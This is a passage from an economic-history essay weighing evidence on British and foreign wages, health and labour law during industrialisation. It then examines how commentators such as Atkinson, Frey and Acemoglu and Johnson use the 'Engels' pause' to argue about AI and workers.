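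In Irwin and Chepeliev's model, repealing the Corn Laws at first raised wages by only about 1 percent and cut landowners' incomes by about 4 percent. After allowing for what each group bought, they find that the poorest 90 percent gained about 0.5 percent and the richest 10 percent lost 1 to 2 percent. The country as a whole gained nothing, because importing more grain raised its price abroad and exporting more cloth to pay for it lowered the price of cloth.

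Repeal mattered more a generation later, because Britain's market was open when railways and steamships made American grain cheap. British wheat cost about 55 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in the early 1870s and less than 23 shillings in 1894. The price of bread fell by less, since bakers also paid for labour and fuel. If bread took a fifth of a family's spending and its price fell by a third, real wages rose by about 7 percent as a result, a fifth of the 36 percent gain Wood estimated for these years. Cheaper imported meat, sugar and tea added to the gain. People in towns benefited most, while many workers left the grain-growing districts.

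Emigration also helped workers who stayed, by making labour scarcer. Alan Taylor and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1997 that emigration after 1870 left Britain's workforce in 1910 about a tenth smaller than it would have been, and that this raised real wages by less than a tenth.

Families with fewer children could live better on the same wage. Couples who married in the 1860s averaged about six children, and those who married in the 1890s averaged about four. If a child needs half as much as an adult, a couple with four children at home needs a third more income than a couple with two to live equally well. But family size fell too late to help many families before the 1890s.

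State schooling came too late to explain the earlier rise in wages. Parliament set up local school boards in 1870 and made attendance compulsory throughout England and Wales in 1880. A child who started school at five in 1871 was only 20 in 1886. Literacy had been rising for decades before 1870, when about four in five bridegrooms could sign their names. Better education may have raised productivity, but the new state schools could have contributed only near the end of the century.

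### Water and sewers

Researchers disagree widely about how much water supplies and sewers lowered death rates. Chapman (2017), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900*, measures each town's investment by its outstanding loans. Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancies in the 1860s. By the 1890s Hull was spending £6.6 a head each year on sanitation and similar public works, compared with £3.2 in Sunderland, and life expectancy in Hull was three years higher.

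The comparison is less convincing because a private company supplied Sunderland's water, and the town's accounts did not include the company's spending. But Chapman also compared changes in death rates with changes in loans within each of several hundred districts over four decades. By this method, investment explains 22 to 25 percent of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900.

Chapman thinks this is too low, because the unhealthiest towns had the most reason to borrow. He therefore used each town's loans in one decade to predict its loans in the next, and related deaths to the predicted amounts. This raised the estimate to between 54 and 60 percent. The method works only if earlier investment affected later deaths through the later stock of loans and in no other way, which is doubtful because a council that borrowed early may also have been better at cleaning streets or isolating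 the sick. In Chapman's favour, he found no link between investment and deaths from violence or childbirth, which sewers should not affect.

Town loans also paid for gasworks, trams and public buildings. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, separated spending on water from spending on sewers in the sixteen largest English towns outside London. They also used death records that earlier researchers had lacked, covering the same areas as the town councils. They calculated the value of each town's waterworks and sewers and tested whether deaths fell more in the five years after that value rose.

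Aidt and colleagues estimate that sewers explained about 13 percent of the fall in death rates between 1880 and 1909. Sewers and water supply together explained 17 percent, but the separate effect of water supply was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Sewers had a larger effect in towns that had already invested heavily in water supply. The study found no clear effect on deaths from diarrhoea or typhoid, the diseases that sewers should do most to prevent. This makes it harder to be sure that sewers caused the improvement.

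Investment in water may have done more good before the mid-1880s than after. In Liverpool, Manchester, Salford and Leeds, it explained 39 percent of the fall in infant mortality between 1845 and 1884, and almost none of the fall afterwards. The first clean supply probably saved many lives, while later reservoirs mainly kept up with population growth. However, four towns are a very small sample.

These results help explain why Chapman's estimates are so much higher. When Aidt and colleagues applied his measure of debt to their sixteen towns, it explained 35 percent of the fall in deaths if they included the 1860s, a decade for which the loan records begin only in 1867. If they started in 1871, it explained only about 11 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

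Harris and Hinde (2018), in *Sanitary Investment and the Decline of Urban Mortality in England and Wales*, are more sceptical. They point out that death rates also fell in the countryside, and that the decline in towns had no obvious relation to how much each had borrowed for water or sanitation. Scarlet fever also became less lethal after 1870, for reasons unrelated to sewers. Davenport and colleagues found that investment in drainage and water could even make cholera worse, as it did in London.

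Sanitation probably explains between an eighth and a third of the fall in urban deaths. Higher wages may explain some of the rest, since better-fed people resist many infections. Life expectancy in the Lancashire towns dipped in the early 1860s, when the American Civil War cut off cotton supplies and the mills laid off workers. But rising wages between 1830 and 1860 did not lengthen lives in the large towns.

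### Factory Acts, unions and the vote

The Factory Acts limited working hours mainly for women and children. The act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and appointed inspectors to enforce the rules. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the hours of women and everyone under 18 in textile mills. Adult men had no legal limit, but many mills could not run without women and young workers, so the men often went home at the same time. Parliament extended the rules to most other factories and workshops in 1867.

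The laws clearly shortened hours in the mills, but they were not the only reason fewer children worked. Nardinelli argues that employers were already hiring fewer young children before 1833, and that better machines and higher family incomes would have reduced child labour anyway, though more slowly.

Outside textiles, strikes did more than laws to shorten hours. Engineers in Newcastle struck for five months in 1871 and won a nine-hour day, and workers in many other trades obtained similar terms within a few years. Trade was booming and employers badly needed labour, which strengthened the workers' position. After the boom ended, the working week hardly shortened for forty years, although real wages kept rising until 1900, so higher pay evidently did not lead automatically to shorter hours.

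Unions gained secure legal status in 1871 and the right to picket peacefully in 1875. They had only about 750,000 members in 1888, roughly one worker in twenty, so their bargaining cannot explain much of the earlier rise in average wages. Membership reached about 2 million by 1900.

In 1875 Parliament abolished criminal penalties for workers who broke an employment contract, a less famous reform that affected workers outside unions too. Until then, a worker who left early could go to prison, and magistrates heard about 10,000 such cases a year. In *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), the economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that employers in textiles, iron and coal prosecuted more workers when demand for labour was high and workers could most easily have found better pay elsewhere. After the reform, wages rose more in counties that had had more prosecutions.

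This is some of the best evidence that the law affected pay. But counties with many prosecutions were often industrial ones, where wages might have risen faster anyway. The link between labour demand and prosecutions also weakens in some tests by other researchers, such as those that allow each region to have its own good and bad years.

The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns and roughly doubled the electorate. The act of 1884 extended similar rules to the countryside, after which about six in ten men, but no women, could vote. Parliament passed the union laws and two of the three main Public Health Acts within eight years of the 1867 reform, as politicians began to compete for working-class votes.

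Studies of town councils found that widening the vote did not always increase spending on public services. Councils decided on most sewers, and many people who paid local property taxes could vote in council elections but not for Parliament. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta found in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England and Wales* (2010) that widening the local vote at first reduced spending on urban amenities, and raised it only once the electorate was fairly broad. In *Democratic Reforms and Opposition to Government Expenditure* (2018), Chapman found almost the reverse, with spending highest where about half of men could vote and lower where more could.

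The two studies differ on which voters resisted, but both find that new voters sometimes preferred lower taxes. A poor family might reasonably object to paying for a reservoir when it could barely pay the rent. Parliament overcame some of this resistance with the Public Health Acts, which required towns to provide clean water and sewage disposal and offered them cheap loans.

### Whether workers needed political power first

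Average real wages began to rise before most workers had political power, growing by about a third between 1830 and 1860. In those years very few working men could vote, most did not belong to a union, and employers could have them jailed for leaving a job. This is strong evidence that economic growth could raise pay without wider voting rights or strong unions.

It is weaker evidence that workers' power made no difference to how much pay rose. After 1860 wages grew faster than before, and faster than output per worker, as one would expect if workers had become better at bargaining. But cheap imported grain arrived in the same decades, and emigration was making labour scarcer. Timing alone can't separate these causes. Naidu and Yuchtman's comparison of counties suggests that workers' legal rights added something to pay, though probably less than productivity growth did.

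The political explanation works better for hours and health. Hours fell in the mills after Parliament limited them, and elsewhere after workers threatened to strike. Large towns became healthier in the same decade that Parliament made sanitation compulsory, though the studies of sewers suggest that sanitation accounts for only part of the improvement.

Even so, workers did not need the vote to influence Parliament. The repeal of the Corn Laws, the Ten Hours Act and the first Public Health Act (1848) all came before 1867. Workers got these reforms partly because some richer people also wanted them. Textile workers had campaigned for shorter hours for years, with help from landowners who disliked the factory owners. Manufacturers who wanted cheaper food and larger export markets strongly supported the Anti-Corn Law League, which led the campaign for repeal.

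The claim that the gains were automatic is therefore most plausible for average pay, but even there it leaves out Parliament's decision to keep admitting foreign grain, which most of Europe's larger countries restricted after 1879. It is much less plausible for things workers could not buy individually, such as sewers. People in Manchester lived hardly any longer in the 1860s than around 1840.

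## Other countries and other periods

Like Britain in the early nineteenth century, some other countries had slow wage growth as they industrialised, but Sweden did not. Slow wage growth may therefore not be a normal stage of industrialisation. British wage figures also exclude people abroad whom the Industrial Revolution affected, including those who grew cotton for British mills and those who lost their markets to British cloth.

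### Before industry

Before 1750, better technology seems to have led mostly to more people, not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put Malthus's explanation into a short model. Output per worker y depends on technology A, land X and the number of workers L:

y = (A × X ÷ L)^α

Land is fixed, so output per worker falls as the number of workers grows. Parents spend a share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so the number of surviving children per adult is:

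n = γ × y ÷ ρ

For simplicity, each child has one parent, so the population is stable when each adult raises one child. This happens when income equals ρ ÷ γ. Technology does not appear in that expression, so an invention raises income only until population growth brings it back to the same level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adults spend a fifth of their income on children, each child costs 2, and α is one half. A hundred adults earn 10 each, and then technology improves by 21 percent.

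| Generation | Adults | Income per adult | Children per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 100 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| First after it | 100 | 11.0 | 1.10 |
| Second | 110 | 10.5 | 1.05 |
| Third | 115 | 10.2 | 1.02 |
| In the end | 121 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

Ashraf and Galor tested the model by comparing countries. Instead of measuring technology directly, they used the number of years since a country's people took up farming, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. This avoided the problem that a large population may itself produce more inventions. Among 31 countries in 1500, a 1 percent longer history of farming went with a 1.34 percent denser population but only 0.16 percent more income per person.

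The income effect was not statistically significant, but the margin of error includes an effect of about 0.4 percent, which would not be trivial. The population figures come from a 1978 atlas whose compilers often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. This practice could have created some of the link between technology and population.

In England, population growth responded weakly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes raised it by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population would have needed between 116 and 354 years to recover half its losses. Earlier studies estimated 107 and 431 years. Because the response was so slow, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade could eventually support wages twice as high as in an economy without growth. English wages in 1750 could therefore have been well above subsistence.

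### Heights in the United States

Average income in the United States grew by 60 percent between 1820 and 1860, according to earlier research cited in *Clarifications of a Puzzle* (Komlos and A'Hearn, 2019). But army records suggest that white men born in 1860 grew up to be more than an inch shorter than those born in 1832.

Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, suspect that this fall in height, like the one among British soldiers, largely reflects changes in who enlisted. They found an average fall of only 0.2 centimetres between about 1825 and 1890 across 21 North American studies.

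Komlos and A'Hearn object that ten of those studies covered Canadians, elites or black Americans, whose heights nobody had expected to follow the same pattern. Without those ten studies, the average fall in height is 0.45 centimetres. The period also combines the decline before the Civil War with the later recovery. They agree that the Union Army took shorter men as the war went on, but even among men who enlisted in the same year, those born later were generally shorter.

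Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to correct for differences between men who enlisted and men who did not. He traced soldiers to the census records of their youth and estimated how likely men of different backgrounds were to enlist. To separate enlistment from height, he used Abraham Lincoln's share of each county's vote in 1860, because support for Lincoln might make men more willing to fight but should not affect their height. The correction reduced the estimated decline in height from 1.29 inches to 0.64.

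The method fails if people in counties that voted for Lincoln also fed their children differently, in ways that Zimran's other data did not capture. But evidence about food also points to a real decline in height. Komlos and A'Hearn cite estimates that Americans' food intake fell by 9 to 14 percent before the Civil War. Farm goods became much more expensive relative to other goods, and wages bought about 13 percent less of them than in the late 1820s. As in Britain, workers gained less from growth because food, unlike manufactured goods, did not become cheap.

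### Sweden and Germany

Swedish workers gained almost as soon as industry began to grow. Ericsson and Molinder (2020), in *Economic Growth and the Development of Real Wages*, collected data on the daily pay of building workers from up to 168 districts a year. They found that the real wages of unskilled helpers rose by 2 percent a year between 1855 and 1900, a total of about 144 percent. These wages grew faster than both output per person and the wages of skilled workers.

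They also compared countries at similar levels of output per person. As Sweden's output per person rose from $2,000 to $3,500 in 2011 prices, between 1880 and 1900, a helper's wage rose from about 1.5 times the cost of a respectable living for a family to almost 2.5 times. When Britain's output per person was in the same range, before 1865, an unskilled London worker's wage stayed at about 1.5 times that cost.

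The comparison somewhat favors Sweden, because the late nineteenth century was a good time for British workers too. But Swedish wages grew faster than London's over those years, and London's wage lead fell from about 80 percent in the 1850s to 40 percent in the 1890s.

Ericsson and Molinder credit the rise in Swedish real wages to emigration to America, which made labour scarcer, and to workers' readiness to move within Sweden. After the 1830s, helpers in towns never earned over 10 percent more than helpers in the countryside, partly because much early industry was rural. Nearly all of the gain came from higher money wages. Cheap imported grain mattered less than one might expect, since a family's basket of goods cost slightly more in 1900 than in 1831.

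Germany was more like Britain. *Economic Growth in Germany, 1500–1850* dates the start of faster growth to the late 1810s. *Real Wages in Germany during the First Phase of Industrialization, 1850-1889* (Pfister 2018) found that industrial and urban workers' real wages grew little in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and rose quickly only from the 1880s. Their incomes became steadier from the 1870s, however, which matters to a family without savings.

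### The people who grew the cotton

By the 1850s enslaved workers in the American South grew roughly three quarters of the cotton that British mills used. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Owners and traders forced about a million enslaved people to move to newer plantations further south and west.

Historians disagree about how much of what enslaved people produced was taken by their owners. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that owners kept about 12 percent of what an enslaved person produced over a lifetime. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), put the owners' share of output at more than half. The estimates differ partly because Fogel and Engerman deducted the cost of raising children, many of whom died before they could work. Neither estimate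 includes the loss of freedom. Ransom and Sutch found that freed people worked about 28 to 37 percent fewer hours per person after emancipation, which suggests how much labour owners had forced from them.

Komlos and A'Hearn write that owners kept up enslaved people's diets because well-fed workers produced more. This cannot be true of young children, because the economic historian Richard Steckel found that enslaved children were extremely short and that about half died before the age of five. The evidence on adults is also uncertain, because Bodenhorn and colleagues found signs of selection in the height records of freed slaves.

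The amount of cotton an enslaved person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode credit mainly new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. Edward Baptist, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), credits whipping and rising daily quotas. Better plants more likely caused the increase, since owners already used violence in 1801, but violence helped them make people work at the new pace.

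Baptist also attributed almost half of American economic activity in 1836 to cotton, directly or indirectly. Olmstead and Rhode showed that he had counted some income more than once and that the crop itself was only about 5 percent of national output.

British workers probably gained a little from slavery. Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth estimated in 2022 that wealth from slavery in Britain's colonies raised British national income by about 3.5 percent by the 1830s, mainly because slaveholders invested in industry. In their model, workers' welfare rose by about 3 percent and capital owners' income by 11 percent. The estimate leaves out any benefit from American cotton and depends on a model of where slaveholders would otherwise have invested.

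### Indian spinners and weavers

India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth until British mills took over its markets. In 1721, Parliament had banned most printed cottons in Britain to protect British textile makers. In the nineteenth century, the mills sold their cloth in India, where the colonial government kept tariffs low.

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about 25 percent in 1750 to under 3 percent in 1880. Much of that fall reflects the growth of factories elsewhere, so it does not show how many Indians lost their work. Amiya Bagchi estimated that in part of Bihar, in eastern India, the share of people who depended on industry fell from at least 18.6 percent around 1810 to 8.5 percent in 1901. Marika Vicziany objected that the early survey he used was too unreliable for such a comparison. His estimate also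 depends on how many people a woman who spun part-time is assumed to have supported.

Historians also disagree about what caused the decline of India's textile industry. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argue that the industry was already in trouble before 1810, because the break-up of the Mughal empire and repeated droughts had made grain expensive and raised weavers' money wages. In their account, British machines became the main cause only after that. Tirthankar Roy points out that many hand weavers survived by using cheap machine-made yarn, and that their output grew in the early twentieth century.

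In India, as in England, hand spinners fared worst. English spinners' children could hope for work in a growing industrial economy, but most of the new jobs that replaced Indian spinning were in Lancashire. Indian families who bought cloth gained from lower prices, but this helped little if they had lost their main winter earnings.

### The world's poor since 1800

Many writers believe that almost everyone was extremely poor before industrial capitalism. Michail Moatsos estimated in 2021 that 76 percent of the world's people could not afford basic needs in 1820, compared with 10 percent in 2018. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits industrial capitalism with starting the escape from poverty.

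Sullivan and Hickel dispute this in *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023). They argue that estimates based on national output are a poor measure of access to essential goods. For example, if villagers lose a common wood and have to buy their fuel, measured output may rise even though nobody is warmer. They instead used wages, heights and death rates from five world regions since the sixteenth century. In *Capitalism, Global Poverty, and the Case for Democratic Socialism* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2023), they conclude that extreme poverty is unlikely to have affected even 75 percent of people before capitalism.

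They also argue that its spread made people poorer, shorter and more likely to die young. They say progress began around the 1880s in north-western Europe and in the twentieth century in most other places. They credit labour, socialist and anti-colonial movements for that progress.

Wage evidence for other countries and periods is a weak guide to whole populations. Critics say wage comparisons rely too much on unskilled men who worked for day wages in towns, according to *Wage systems and inequalities in global history* by Carvalhal, Lucassen and colleagues. Most people were farmers. As in Britain, the results also depend on how many days a year people worked.

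Sullivan and Hickel's dates do not fit British wages well either, which were already rising by the 1840s. Their account better fits the health of Britain's large towns.

Some of the dispute is about what to count as progress. Noahpinion's *Against Hickelism* objects to Hickel's habit of judging modern poverty by a single line of $7.40 a day, because a person whose income rises from $2 to $6 is much better off but still counts as poor. The same objection applies to lower lines. But Hickel's case against colonialism does not depend on the line. His complaint in *A letter to Steven Pinker* is about how industrialisation was carried out, and the poverty figures cannot show how India would have fared if it had been free to industrialise on its own terms.

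In 2025, Moatsos and de Zwart published a comparison of wages using evidence from 86 markets on four continents. They calculated the cheapest diet that could keep a worker alive in each place and year, then added the cost of keeping warm. King's College London's *Global study reshapes understanding of historic wage gaps between nations* (2026) reports that this lowers estimated real wages in London and Amsterdam but hardly changes those in Delhi. Even so, England was ahead of China and India by the early eighteenth century. De Zwart's *The long‐run evolution of global real wages* (2025) likewise dates the lead of England and the Low Countries over Asia to about 1720.

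These results partly support each side. England's lead over India began before Britain ruled any large part of India, so colonial rule cannot have created that lead, though it may have widened it. Wages in Mexico City were as high as in England around 1700 and then collapsed during the eighteenth century, so Mexico's poverty in 1820 was partly recent. But wages there had been high after almost two centuries of Spanish rule, which does not fit a simple account of decline under colonialism.

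### Wages since 1900

For about 25 years after the Second World War, American workers' pay kept up with output. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, estimated in 2015 that output per hour rose by 97 percent between 1948 and 1973, while a typical worker's hourly pay, including benefits, rose by 91 percent. From 1973 to 2014 output per hour rose by another 72 percent, but typical pay rose by only 9 percent.

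More recent figures are similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median full-time worker's pay at $1,196 a week in the second quarter of 2025. Adjusted for consumer prices, this was only about 11 percent more than in early 1979.

The result depends on the price index, as it does with Feinstein's and Clark's estimates. The government's other main index, which allows more fully for people switching to cheaper goods, would raise the gain since 1979 to roughly a third. Even by the less favourable index, women's median weekly pay rose by about 30 percent over these years, while men's hardly changed. More women took full-time jobs, which held down the overall median because they earned less than men on average.

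Prices also explain part of the gap between pay and output, as they did in Britain before 1840. Bivens and Mishel attribute over two thirds of the gap since 1973 to rising inequality, and the rest to consumer prices rising faster than the prices of what workers produced. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found in 2018 that when productivity grew one percentage point faster, median pay grew 0.7 to 1 point faster. So productivity growth probably still raised typical pay, while other changes held it down.

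The gains in real median wages since 1973 came in short bursts. DeLong's *When Median Take-Home Pay Packets Only Rise Once a Generation* (2026) quotes the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who adjusted for changes in the workforce and used one price index throughout. He found that wages stagnated from 1973 to 1995 and from 2000 to 2014, and may be stagnating again. They grew from 1996 to 2000 and from 2015 to 2022, when almost everyone who wanted a job could find one.

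DeLong concludes that the typical American gets a real pay rise only when employers are short of workers. Two bursts of pay growth in fifty years are not much evidence, and productivity also grew unusually fast in the late 1990s, which may have helped raise pay. But the idea fits Sweden, where emigration made workers scarce, and the British engineers who won a nine-hour day during the boom of 1871.

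## How the record is used to argue about AI and workers

Writers on AI use the Industrial Revolution to support opposite predictions, often because they are answering different questions. In a primer on AI, the economist Paul Krugman asks separately whether technology can cause mass unemployment and whether workers can lose ground while their productivity rises. Britain did not have mass unemployment across the whole economy, but some workers lost ground, and average pay lagged behind productivity for decades.

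### The case for broad gains

The simplest argument is that technology made people better off in the past, so AI will too. Schlott calls history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented. At the Chinese seminar that East Money reported on, the Peking University economist Su Jian argued that technical progress raises employment in the long run, and mentioned sewing machines and computers. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that if each wave of technology had raised unemployment, only a small and shrinking number of people would still have jobs.

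The historical premise is sound over a century or more, but it leaves open how long workers had to wait and which of them gained. When the sewing machine came to English bootmaking, new jobs replaced nearly all the lost craft jobs, but many of the new jobs were in different places.

Robert Atkinson writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), he argues that activists want to slow AI partly because they believe British workers waited more than fifty years to benefit from industrialisation. He calls this belief "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong", and concludes that it gives legislators no reason to hold AI back.

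The first of the two studies Atkinson relies on is Lindert and Williamson's 1983 paper in the *Economic History Review*. It estimated large gains after 1820, but later research found much smaller ones. For 1815 to 1851, Acemoglu and Johnson report increases of 51 percent in Clark's series, 25 percent in Allen's and 21 percent in Feinstein's. Even if the original estimate were right, there would still be a delay, because 1820 was half a century after Arkwright and Watt patented their machines.

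The second study, by Crafts, finds that the labour share changed little and that output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830. Atkinson reports these findings correctly and infers that there was too little new output for either workers or owners to capture. This is a good reply to the claim that factory owners took most of the gains from workers. But the same study finds that real wages were only 11.6 percent higher in 1820 than in 1770. Atkinson therefore has good evidence about why wages rose slowly, but he wrongly treats it as evidence that wages did not rise slowly.

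Atkinson also argues that people should distrust the term "Engels' pause" because of what Engels's followers did, and he writes as if Engels had coined it. Allen coined the term, and his estimates do not depend on Engels's politics. Atkinson's point about competition is better. Firms that adopted labour-saving machines had to cut their prices when rivals installed the same machines, so they couldn't keep the whole gain. This happened in cotton, but cheaper cloth helped foreign customers as well as British ones, and it did little for a weaver who spent most of his pay on food.

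The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful case, mainly about unemployment. It argues that AI could cause mass unemployment only by spreading much faster than any earlier technology. It cites the economist Robert Gordon, who found that income per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown faster than about 2.5 percent a year since 1300. Jobs in the leading economy have therefore disappeared slowly too. The article concludes that politicians, not machines, were to blame for slow wage growth in Britain, which it attributes to slow productivity growth and to food made expensive by war and tariffs.

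The article's account of productivity agrees with Crafts, but it exaggerates what politicians did. Living costs fell sharply after the French wars, yet real wages still hardly rose, and abolishing the Corn Laws would have raised them only slightly. The article also says that the average employer paid workers "reasonably fairly", but a stable labour share is poor evidence for this because it can't show what people would have earned if they could have left a job without risking prison.

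The Economist notes that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. The population roughly tripled over about the same period, so this shows that jobs kept up with population growth, but not that machines created the jobs. The article also says that the mix of occupations changed little before the 1850s, which is hard to reconcile with the disappearance of hand spinning.

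Its treatment of unrest is also weak. It points out that riots were less common nationally in the early 1800s than later in the century, when wages were rising. But that does not refute Caprettini and Voth, who compared places and found more riots in 1830 where farmers had threshing machines.

In *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026), the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes another claim from The Economist, that technological progress has never in modern history hurt "the overall demand for human labour". This is probably true of overall demand, which grew even as demand for hand spinners fell almost to nothing.

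### The case for a long delay

James Pethokoukis is usually optimistic about technology, but in an August 2025 *Washington Post* column, which Atkinson quotes, he warned that AI could repeat Engels' pause. He wrote that early mechanisation mainly enriched factory owners, and that workers' long wait to share the gains led to years of unrest. Britain's leaders pressed ahead anyway, and later generations became much richer. Pethokoukis fears that today's politicians would slow AI down rather than wait. He sees the delay as a political danger to the technology, so his conclusion is almost the opposite of what most people who cite the pause want.

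The newsletter piece *The pause before the gale* describes a milder possibility, an "Engels' Pause in a minor key". AI spreads gradually through offices and logistics, entry-level jobs become scarcer, and many workers' wages lag behind productivity without mass unemployment.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey developed a similar argument in *The Technology Trap* (2019). Before industrialisation, rulers often blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared unrest. British governments eventually sided with the machines' owners and used troops against rioters, so industry grew, but workers suffered for decades. Workers today can vote, so they may block AI if it replaces them and they don't share in the gains. Everyone would then lose the long-run benefits.

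According to Crafts, Frey relies on Allen's figures of 46 percent growth in output per worker and 12 percent growth in real wages. Frey also says that profits' share of national income doubled over the first four decades of the nineteenth century. The table compares these claims with Allen's data and Crafts's revision.

| Measure | Frey, as Crafts reports | Allen's data | Crafts's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
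| Output per worker, 1780–1840 | up 46% | up 39%, once corrected | up 38% |
| Real wages, 1780–1840 | up 12% | up 18% | up 21% |
| Share of profits, 1800–1840 | doubled | 25.9% to 38.5% | 25.9% to 28.3% |
| Labour share, 1800–1840 | fell | 55.8% to 49.0% | 55.8% to 59.2% |

Output per worker grew 3.8 times as much as real wages in percentage terms on Frey's figures, and about 1.8 times as much on Crafts's. The profit share did not double even in Allen's data, where it rose by about half. These corrected figures don't support Frey's claim that the gains went overwhelmingly to industrialists. His political argument still mostly holds, because it depends only on slow wage growth and violent resistance to machines, and Britain had both.

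Machajewski still used the old figures of 46 and 12 percent in September 2026, six years after Crafts's correction, and wrote that the gains went "almost entirely to the owners of capital". Roytburg (2026) states as fact in the *Fortune* article *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it* that pay stagnated for more than fifty years, and adds that the pause "may be happening again". In December, 蒋 (2026) used the term "Engels' pause" in *人工智能浪潮下，如何避免“恩格斯停顿”？* ("How can we avoid an 'Engels' pause' in the AI wave?"), an article on the Chinese news site China.com.cn.

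Roytburg's evidence about the present comes from Bank of America economists, who found that profits were growing relative to wages in the United States. She acknowledges that American productivity growth picked up around the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. If labour's share of income is falling in America, this also weakens the comparison with Britain between 1800 and 1840, where the share probably fell little or not at all.

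The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI will make a few people rich and the rest poorer. Believers IAS's *An Engels' Pause in an AI-Shaped World*, a study guide for Indian civil service candidates, presents this as a possible modern Engels' pause. But Hinton is predicting something worse, because even Feinstein's estimates show a small gain for the average British worker by 1840. His prediction for most people is closer to what happened to the hand-loom weavers.

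Vajiram IAS, another exam-preparation site, says broad prosperity came only after reforms and new social contracts. The claim is partly right about health and working hours, but average real wages rose by about a third between 1830 and 1860, before most workers could vote or join a secure union.

### Acemoglu and Johnson on technology and power

Acemoglu and Johnson make the most developed argument that workers may not gain from AI, in *Power and Progress* and in their 2024 paper on Ricardo and Thompson. They reject the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the belief that any technology which raises productivity will eventually raise wages. In their view, workers benefit only if new technology increases employers' need for labour and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

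The first condition depends on how much one more worker adds to output. In a standard simple model, this is a fraction of output per worker:

m = s × y

Here y is output per worker, m is what one more worker adds, and s is labour's weight in production. If s never changed, anything that raised y would also raise m, and the bandwagon would work. But s falls when machines take over tasks people used to do.

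In an invented example, output per worker is £100 a year and s is 0.6, so one more worker adds £60. A machine then raises output per worker to £120 but lowers s to 0.45. One more worker now adds £54, so competitive wages fall by 10 percent even though output per worker has risen by 20 percent. If the technology also creates new tasks for people that raise s to 0.55, one more worker adds £66 and wages can rise. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore care less about how productive a technology is than about whether it creates work that only people can do.

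The second condition is workers' power, because where employers and workers bargain over pay, employers can keep most of a productivity gain if the workers are weak. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Factory owners in the same district agreed not to hire people who had quit a neighbour's mill, and the government did not enforce the law against such agreements.

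The machines could shift power. A jenny fitted in a cottage, while the larger spinning machines needed a mill, whose owner decided who could use them and on what terms. As early as 1780, cotton spinners complained to Parliament that the jennies were in the hands of the poor and the patent machines mostly in the hands of the rich. Acemoglu and Johnson follow Thompson in counting the loss of independence as a harm in itself, as well as a reason why workers were paid less.

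They add that people choose which technologies to develop and how to use them. Spinning machines, for example, did not require a fourteen-hour day. They argue that Britain took a better path from about 1850, when railways, heavy industry and American methods of making standardised parts created work in design, repair and offices, while voting rights and unions gave workers more bargaining power.

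Acemoglu and Johnson apply the same reasoning to AI. If firms use it mainly to automate work and watch employees, its effects could be as bad as those of the early factories, or worse. If developers instead build tools that help people solve problems and make decisions, workers are more likely to share the gains. By 2024 they saw some evidence that firms were mostly automating. Knowable Magazine reports that they want governments to intervene, including with retraining programmes. Kishtainy draws a similar conclusion and cites teaching and medicine, where AI could help design programmes for individual students and patients that need more staff to deliver.

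Acemoglu and Johnson's argument depends much less on the 46 and 12 percent figures than Frey's does. They cite Feinstein's 12 percent and do not discuss Crafts's finding that the labour share held steady, but their main evidence is about cotton, where the record supports them. They calculate that average weekly pay across the industry, including hand-loom weavers, fell from 16s 8d in 1806 to 9s in 1820. They also find that even factory workers' real wages rose little between about 1820 and 1850. However, they attribute too much of the early fall in weavers' pay to the power loom, when much of it came from too many people taking up weaving.

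Their claim that technology created few new tasks before the railways is less secure. Crafts cites Allen's social tables, in which lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 (8.6 percent of all families) in 1798 to 649,000 (15.4 percent) in 1846. He takes this as a sign that new tasks were multiplying. This evidence is inconclusive, because much of the growth may have come after 1830, and some of these families probably kept shops or did other work that was not new.

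Acemoglu and Johnson also think wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for their share, and the MIT Stone Center repeats this in its summary of their paper. The wage growth of 1830 to 1860 is strong evidence against this claim. Elsewhere in the paper they say only that helpful technology does not guarantee gains for workers without power, which fits the evidence better, particularly Naidu and Yuchtman's finding that wages rose faster in places where the end of prosecutions had freed more workers to leave their jobs.

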